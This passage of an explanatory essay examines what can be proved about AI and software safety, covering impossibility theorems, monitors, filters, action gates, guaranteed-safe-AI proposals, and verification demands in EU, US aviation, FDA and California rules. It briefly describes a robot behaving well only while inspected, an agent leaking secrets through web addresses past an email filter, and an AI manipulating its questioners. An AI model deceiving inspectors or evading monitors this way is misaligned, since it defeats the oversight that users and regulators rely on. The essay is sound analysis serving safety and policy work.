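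They also consider an inspector who reads the robot's program and tests it before giving a verdict, which the robot can see. The robot behaves well during the test, and afterwards it breaks the rule only if it has passed. The verdict is therefore wrong either way, whether the inspector is an algorithm or a person. This is less alarming than it sounds. Failing the robot is technically wrong because the robot then behaves perfectly, but few people would want to buy a robot programmed this way.

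Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that nobody can build a general "ethical governor", a device that blocks a robot's unethical actions as the robot works. Their conclusion is too strong for rules that a monitor can check at the moment of action, such as the filter rule. With ethics, the difficulty is recognising that an action is unethical. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend designing robots to be correct from the start, which their theorems do not rule out.

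### AI that rewrites itself

A proof that an AI is safe today may not apply after the AI changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule can make at least one safe program unsafe, under some technical conditions no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next update will change its safety. He concludes that only an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such an AI is no longer general.

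The theorems don't rule out proving that a particular AI system stays safe as it is updated. For example, the required property might be that a program gives an answer for every input. Under one possible update rule, the new version first runs the old one on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the new version runs for ever. Otherwise, it gives the old version's answers plus 1. This rule can turn a program that has the property into one that doesn't, as the theorem requires. But if the first version always answers 1, the later versions always answer 2, 3, 4 and so on. The program's behaviour changes with every update, and it is still easy to prove that every version answers every input.

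Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if the AI can make only certain kinds of changes, and that developers can stop the AI after each change and check the new version before it runs. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor that can judge a general AI must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on for ever. But with proof-carrying code, a small fixed program can check the work of a far more capable AI. He objects that this method would stop the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs were too long, which is a real drawback. His worry about supervisors is more reasonable when they offer opinions instead of proofs. And if people assume that a supervisor never makes a false claim, Panigrahy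 and Sharan's result implies that it can't settle every case that people can.

### How the general problem comes back

The theorems leave room for proofs about particular systems, but some features of current AI do bring back part of the difficulty.

Many AI agents write programs and run them. If an agent will run any program that a stranger sends it, predicting the agent requires predicting all those programs, which no method can do. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code. They could, but agents now do much of their work by writing code, so a complete ban would make them less useful. A milder restriction would let an agent freely run programs that come with a proof and confine the others to a sandbox.

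Training causes a different problem. An engineer can write a controller with the proof in mind. The developer of a language model chooses its architecture, training data and training method, but training sets the billions of weights, and nobody knows why each part works. No theorem rules out a proof about the finished model, but even transformers millions of times smaller are still hard to verify.

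### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorems but are more hopeful. They want developers to build AI from parts that provably have the required property and to combine them in ways that preserve it. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. If its inputs have at most *L* bits, somebody could then check it by trying all of them, roughly 2ᴸ.

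Since that would usually take far too long, they also suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each answer and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. As long as the model and the judge both finish, the system can never give an answer that the judge rejects.

This guarantee does not cover an agent that calls the model in an endless loop, because the agent may keep running even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state. Developers could instead give the agent a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward for continuing.

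Stopping matters less than the paper's title suggests. An engine controller that never stops can still be proved to obey the filter rule, and some questions about programs that always stop are undecidable. Limits on inputs and memory make checking possible in principle, and every real computer already has them. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of cases to about 2⁸⁰, but ten bytes of memory have that many possible states.

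A developer has to check only the systems it uses. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that checking one finite system doesn't cover all possible finite systems, and that no algorithm can cover them all.

The filter is the more practical idea, because nobody has to try every input. Its weakness is that it relies on a judge, which Melo and colleagues assume accepts exactly what people would want. They acknowledge that defining such a judge is the main difficulty, and that the answer to a decidable question can still be "no".

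### Checking requests instead of programs

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) of the software company Mashin proposes letting an AI run any computation but giving it no direct way to act. To send an email or change a database, the AI has to submit a request in a standard format. A gate checks whether the AI has permission, then carries out the request or refuses it. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the gate examines requests and doesn't have to analyse the program that made them. McCann acknowledges that operating systems have long handled programs' requests this way. He reports machine-checked proofs that every action in his design passes through the gate, and he measured no noticeable delay from the checks.

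He explains why a gate should cover every possible action. Suppose a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways an agent can act. If the agent's actions are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 100 is not covered is 63 per cent.

McCann gives the example of an agent that can query a database, browse the web and send emails, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent could leak secret data by putting it in a web address and visiting that address. In his design, the visit would have to pass through the gate, but the gate might well allow it, since the agent has permission to browse and a secret in an address is hard to detect. A stricter rule, such as no browsing after the agent has read secret data, would prevent the leak but also block many harmless visits.

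McCann accepts that his gate would enforce even a bad policy, and that developers would have to rebuild most existing agents to use it. A gate is also little help if the permitted action is talking to people. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI limited to answering questions could still manipulate the people who ask them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

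The filter and the gate both need somebody to define harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make that definition an explicit part of their programme. The paper's seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want AI systems to come with a guarantee made up of three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects the world.
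- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the engine controller, the world model might state how often each speed sensor sticks at zero. The specification might allow the filter to go off on the road once in a billion hours. The verifier would then have to prove that the controller stays within this limit.

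Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the world model is the weak point. Proofs need exact rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like a complete set. Even with the rules, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one type of proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

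Dickson also says that supporters of the programme expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that they don't, because a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. The world model can also be inexact and err on the safe side, much as an analyser that works with ranges includes values that never occur. Engineers can usually design safe bridges with approximate models by adding a safety margin.

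This answer works well for bridges and speed sensors but is less convincing when applied to people. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She sees it as a way to use AI systems that may be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with directly. A critic of the post asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that errs on the safe side, or specify that an AI mustn't exploit that psychology. A model that included everything a person might do after reading a message would probably be too broad to be used to prove anything useful.

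The programme could avoid this problem by limiting such AI to tasks with checkable results, such as writing verified software. The same critic asked how much of the economy's valuable work that would cover. Another commenter called the idea of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", though a reader replied that AI could still do a lot for software security. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

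In early 2025, even supporters of the programme accepted that it had no compelling demonstration yet. Since then, AI agents have made proofs about software much cheaper to produce, as the xv6 project shows. This helps with the verifier but much less with the world model. The world model for xv6 had to describe little more than a processor and its devices, yet the researchers still found a mistake in the official description of the processor.

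### Where the sides really disagree

Part of the dispute is only about the word "safe". Brcic and Yampolskiy rule out certainty but say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of that kind. Brcic and Yampolskiy rule out certainty because deduction has limits and because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The second reason is better, since even a perfect proof about the controller's code can't guarantee that the speed sensor works.

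In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI. But he and Brcic note in their survey that one of his earlier proofs relies on self-referential paradoxes and would equally show that people can't control themselves.

A more important disagreement is whether a highly capable AI needs the freedom to run unchecked programs or rewrite itself. Alfonseca and colleagues count the ability to run any program as part of superintelligence, while CSER thinks that an AI could surpass people without running arbitrary code. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same work with and without restrictions. If the restricted agent did nearly as well, developers would have little reason to accept the extra risk. If it did much worse, companies would be tempted to remove the restrictions, however good the proofs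 were.

Dickson and the supporters of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether anyone can model the physical world well enough. A fair test would be to publish a guarantee for a real machine and then count its failures. This test couldn't confirm a limit as strict as one failure in a billion hours, so confidence in a guarantee that strict would have to come from separate evidence about each part of the world model.

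Defining harm may be harder still. One team could write a definition precise enough for a computer to apply, and another could look for harmful actions that it allows and harmless ones that it forbids. The second team might well find no such errors for a machine that moves boxes around an empty warehouse, but it would probably find one quickly for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

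## Which regulatory demands for verification can be met?

A legislature can regulate software without first defining every kind of harm. It can demand several kinds of evidence, and the theorems rule out only some of them. Most legal demands for verification fall into five groups, shown here for the engine controller:

| What the law demands | Example | Can the maker comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee about all behaviour | The controller will never do anything harmful | No, because nobody has listed what to prove |
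| A proof of a named property | The filter never goes off while the speed reading is above zero | Often, if engineers design the controller for it |
| A statistical bound | The controller breaks the rule on at most one drive in a thousand | Yes, with about 3,000 random drives, but not for extremely rare failures |
| A documented process | The maker reviews every change and records every test | Yes, but the records are only indirect evidence of how the controller behaves |
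| Evidence for later review | The controller logs every moment when the filter is off | Yes, if engineers build the log in from the start |

A proof about the filter covers every input, as a guarantee about all behaviour would, but only the filter has a written statement of what to prove.

The law must also let officials refuse a controller submitted without enough evidence. If they had to approve every compliant controller and reject all others, they would again need a procedure that decides every case correctly, which Rice's theorem rules out.

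### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that mark exams, sort job applications or assess borrowers. Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, includes the words "Testing shall ensure that high-risk AI systems perform consistently for their intended purpose". Testing can't literally ensure this, because it can reveal inconsistent performance but can't rule it out. Two paragraphs later, however, Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is a demand for a statistical bound that testing can supply.

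Suppose a company that sells exam-marking software sets a limit of one misgraded script in a hundred. If examiners re-mark 300 randomly chosen scripts and find no mistakes, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the limit. If they find three mistakes, the sample has to contain about 775 scripts to support the same claim.

Software can grade accurately on average and still treat one group badly. If only six of the 300 scripts came from pupils with dyslexia, and the software graded all six correctly, it might still misgrade up to 39 per cent of such pupils' scripts. Article 9 requires providers to consider the effects on children and vulnerable groups, but it doesn't require a separate threshold for each group.

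The rest of Article 9 is cautiously worded too. Providers must analyse "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and reduce them "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider makes that judgement and assesses its own compliance, so the main weakness of these rules is that a company can choose a threshold that is easy to meet.

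*Article 15*, also in the Commission's edition, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives customers and regulators a figure to check. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Impossibility theorems do not exempt companies from this duty, because it covers only what is possible.

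The range of systems that can be verified also changes. *Recital 74*, in the Commission's edition, ties accuracy and robustness to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Three tools can now verify every property used in the competition for small collision-avoidance networks, which once took days to check. A company that sells a network of that size without verifying it might reasonably have to explain why, but nobody could expect a large language model to be verified in the same way.

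The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and providers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. An investigator can then find out what the system did to a particular person, even if nobody could have predicted it.

### Waiting for the standards

The EU leaves much of the task of defining "appropriate" to European standards bodies, which write technical documents called harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A system that conforms to such a standard counts as meeting the corresponding requirement of the Act unless somebody shows otherwise.

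The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in a 2026 amendment to the Act. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

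The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. Standards for measuring accuracy or robustness are still in preparation, so the EU has not yet settled what counts as a good result.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. Meeting those demands may well be expensive, but Articles 9 and 15, as worded, don't require the impossible. Companies have a more immediate problem, which is that they can't tell how much evidence will be enough.

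Leaving the thresholds to standards bodies could also make a choice such as how many pupils software may misgrade look like a technical detail. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities"

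The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products that contain software and connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It requires makers to sell these products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A maker can check for known vulnerabilities by comparing the product's components with lists of published flaws. If the rule omitted the word "known", it would require proof that a product has no security holes at all, which hardly any maker could supply.

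The word "exploitable" narrows the rule further, because the Act applies it only to flaws that an adversary could effectively use in practical conditions. The third PHP flaw of October 2026 let attackers run code only under an unusual combination of settings. If a maker can show that its product never uses those settings, the flaw is known but not exploitable in that product. Showing this means proving a named property, which may take only a few minutes.

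Much depends on who has to know about a fault. A security firm found one in PHP in August 2026, and PHP released a fix on 21 October. A maker that shipped the faulty version on 1 October would probably not have known about the fault, but by 22 October it would have had no excuse, although the code was the same.

Because the requirement covers only "known" flaws, it could also discourage makers from looking for new ones. The Act deals with this by requiring "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, and by making companies fix flaws during a support period that is normally at least five years. Makers must therefore help find new flaws as well as check for known ones. Since September 2026, they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product.

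Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. The first European standard to support it came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Aircraft

Regulators of aircraft software long ago stopped demanding a measured failure rate, because no feasible amount of testing could show fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They instead use DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must do the checking.

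Many of the objectives concern the link between requirements and code. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. They derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If the tests missed some code, the engineers have to explain what it is for. A hidden condition like Volkswagen's would be hard to explain, since no legitimate requirement would include it.

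At level A, the tests must also achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*. For every condition in a decision, engineers have to show that changing that condition alone can change the outcome. Suppose a controller opens a valve if the engine is hot and the pressure is high. Three tests are enough:

| Engine hot? | Pressure high? | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | opens |
| No | Yes | stays shut |
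| Yes | No | stays shut |

The first two tests differ only in temperature, and the first and third only in pressure. A decision with ten conditions typically needs about 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

DO-178C treats meeting all 71 objectives as grounds for confidence in the software, but doesn't derive a failure rate from it. Omitting the rate is honest, but it makes the standard hard to evaluate, because nobody has measured how much each objective reduces the risk of an accident.

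RTCA also published a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets a company use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the company must justify the proof's assumptions. It must still run some tests on the real hardware, which would catch, for example, errors in the description of the processor. Airbus had replaced some tests of individual procedures with proofs on the A380 before the supplement existed.

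Neither a proof nor a good process helps much if the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its requirements specified, but on each aircraft it relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wing, and that sensor gave wrong readings.

DO-178C is also a poor fit for neural networks, because an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for one weight among millions.

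### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software in medical devices, including radiation machines like the one whose bug led to three deaths. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) acknowledges that "a developer cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. The FDA therefore describes validation largely as reaching a "level of confidence" that the device meets its requirements and users' needs.

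Aviation engineers get a list of objectives, including the type of coverage their tests must achieve. The FDA's looser guidance recommends planning, reviews, tests and records, and lets the device maker decide how much of each the risk justifies. Since 2023 the FDA has asked for more documentation if a software failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the FDA some other way.

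This flexibility suits an agency that oversees everything from thermometers to surgical robots, but it also lets weak evidence through. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, and many of the problems involved software. In response, the agency asked makers of new pumps for an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. A reviewer can then look for the claims with the weakest support instead of reading thousands of pages of test results to work out whether they show that the pump is safe.

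Test evidence applies only to the version of a program that was tested, which is a problem for AI. In 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on a partial solution. A company that makes an AI device can submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This arrangement relies on the company's promise to follow a process, backed by a statistical test, and it works only for changes that the company can foresee.

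### California's retreat from "exclude the possibility"

California tried to regulate the most powerful AI models with a bill called SB 1047. Over successive drafts, legislators moved from a demand about what a model can do to one about how its developer behaves.

The version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 required safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. A developer could avoid most of them by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. One such capability was making it much easier to create a biological weapon that could kill many people. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that other people might later make to the model.

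This demand comes close to requiring a guarantee about all of a model's behaviour. If testers fail to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, the model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Somebody else may later find a better prompt or retrain the model on biology papers. The word "reasonably" kept the demand from being strictly impossible to meet, and developers of weak models could have met it easily. But nobody knew what would count as a sufficient demonstration for a very capable model.

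Later drafts required "reasonable assurance" instead, and in August 2024 legislators changed this to "reasonable care". In the final version, a developer had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Courts have long judged reasonable care by what a sensible person would have done with the knowledge available, so a developer could comply even if its model later turned out to be dangerous.

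The final bill also required an outside audit every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them.

A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

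Any company can meet these demands because it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can punish it for ignoring them but not for choosing them badly. This resembles the procedural regularity that Kroll and colleagues wanted for the visa lottery, and in both cases the rules themselves may be bad. The published frameworks may still be valuable, because rivals, journalists and legislators can compare them and ask why one company tolerates a risk that another doesn't.

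### Auditors by the end of December

SB 53 doesn't require audits, but Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the federal government that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

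The companies must therefore choose auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. If the auditors follow those standards, they will mainly check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. An accountant can do this without solving any problem in computer science. A company could pass such an audit while its model misbehaves in ways that none of the controls would detect.

Audits are still worth doing, because checking that a company ran the tests it reported, on the same model it released, rules out several easy ways to cheat. But the public may take "audited" to mean "safe". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can hide problems and help justify badly designed AI. Auditors can reduce this risk by reporting which properties they tested, on how many cases, and what they didn't examine.

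### Can benchmarks work like crash tests?

Politicians often compare AI with cars and drugs, which regulators test before people can buy them. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that the comparison fails. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators test a product on a few cases and draw conclusions about all the others.
2. To do so, they need a theory of cause and effect. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour, physics implies that it will also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller.
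3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, because a trained model may rely on any pattern in its data.
4. Therefore a benchmark, however large, can't show how a model will behave on new cases.

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. The regulator's benchmark includes "Can you help me build a bomb?" and some harmless questions about tents and cakes. By chance, every dangerous request in it contains the word "help" and no harmless one does. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" gets full marks, but it would answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real models do pick up such accidental patterns. One that the researchers mention tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a".

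The best reply is that random sampling works without a theory of cause and effect. Suppose the regulator records what children say to such toys, draws 3,000 requests at random and finds no bad answers. The toy's rate of bad answers is then below one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence, even if the toy recognises dangerous requests only by the word "help". If dangerous requests without that word came up more often than once in a thousand, the sample would probably have included one. Waymo's injury record is convincing for the same reason, though nobody can explain every decision its cars make.

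Regulators of drugs and cars also depend on theory less than the argument suggests. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works, because trials showed that it helped. And cars that passed crash tests haven't always been safe at lower speeds. American safety officials estimate that front airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. The airbags had to protect an unbelted adult-sized dummy in a much faster crash, so they inflated with great force. Officials later added tests with smaller dummies.

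Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that regulators of cars and drugs make mistakes, but argue that those mistakes lead to better theories, whereas a model's failure may teach us little about its next failure. They also object that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, so the models end up fitted to the benchmark. This is a serious problem when the questions are fixed, and drawing a new random sample for each attempt mostly solves it, but not completely. A toy that gives a bad answer to one request in a thousand has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If a company submits 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The regulator could compensate by limiting the number of attempts or by using about 6,000 tests each time.

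Sampling still leaves a lot uncovered. If 10,000 toys each get 50 requests a day, a rate of one in a thousand means up to 500 bad answers a day. The sample also doesn't measure how the toy will respond to a teenager who sets out to trick it, or to what children will ask after a new film comes out. So Stanovsky and colleagues are right that benchmarks can't support a promise about unfamiliar or hostile inputs, but they go too far in concluding that no benchmark can predict anything.

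They also suspect that regulators don't know about the problem, which seems unfair to the EU at least. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and Article 9 calls for probabilities, not certainty. But the Act leaves the method of measurement to others, as they complain.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses instead of models. For dangerous uses, such as border control, a person would have to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the model scored. For games and spam filters, a warning label like those on cigarettes would be enough. This is simple to enforce, but it relies heavily on the overseer, who they warn may end up approving whatever the model suggests. A regulator can test for this by slipping known mistakes into the overseer's work and counting how many get through.

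### "Nobody could have proved it"

Companies might also use the theorems as an excuse. Suppose a regulator orders a lender to show that its program doesn't use an applicant's sex. The lender's lawyers reply that the order is impossible to obey, because this is a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour and such properties are undecidable by Rice's theorem.

Each statement but the last is roughly true. The lender is responsible for only one program, which it wrote or bought. The lender could delete the applicant's sex from the form before the program runs, and a short proof would then show that the program's decision doesn't depend on that entry. The program might still infer sex from other information, such as a first name, so the regulator should also compare approval rates for men and women.

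Computer scientists sometimes make this excuse easier by overstating the theorem. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) writes that because of Rice's theorem, the guarantees of systems for content moderation, code review and AI verification can never be total, and that treating them as total is a false claim. He suggests that students use the theorem to test what companies promise. That is a good exercise for a product advertised as catching every fault in every program, but it would be a mistake to apply it to seL4, whose developers proved a precise statement about one kernel on every input. A student who learns that guarantees are always false may later advise a company that it needn't offer any.

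Desai and Kroll argue in *Trust but Verify* that the burden of verification belongs to whoever builds or deploys the system. Where the law sets a standard, as it does for car emissions, the maker should design software whose compliance it can demonstrate. A maker that chooses a design nobody can analyse is responsible for the resulting lack of evidence. Desai and Kroll also want protection for whistle-blowers, since an employee may know about a cheat that no outside test would find.

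Kroll and colleagues argue that choosing a machine learning system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one was available, is itself a design decision. It is fair to ask a company that makes this choice what it gained, though they don't want to forbid any technique and don't propose particular rules on liability.

A demand for proof can be too strict. Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never give harmful medical advice, and no doctor can offer such a proof either. A regulator who insisted on one would keep out even a chatbot that made half as many mistakes as the people it replaced. The company is right that it can't provide this proof, but the regulator should still ask for the best evidence available. The company could supply an error rate measured on randomly chosen cases, a comparison with doctors on the same cases, limits on what the chatbot may do without a human, and records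 for investigating complaints.

When a company says that it can't verify something, it may mean that the task is impossible, that nobody has defined the property, or that the work would cost too much. Only the first is a mathematical claim. The claim about cost is worth rechecking every year or so, because AI agents have made proofs about software much cheaper since seL4 was verified.

European law will soon put some of this burden on makers in court. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a company fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it because the product is so complex. In both cases the company can try to prove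 otherwise.

Under the directive, a maker can still escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The EU's highest court ruled in 1997, on the same defence in an older law, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the rest of the industry was doing. A lender or carmaker that cited Turing's and Rice's results in its defence would therefore have to show that nobody could have found the particular fault in that program.
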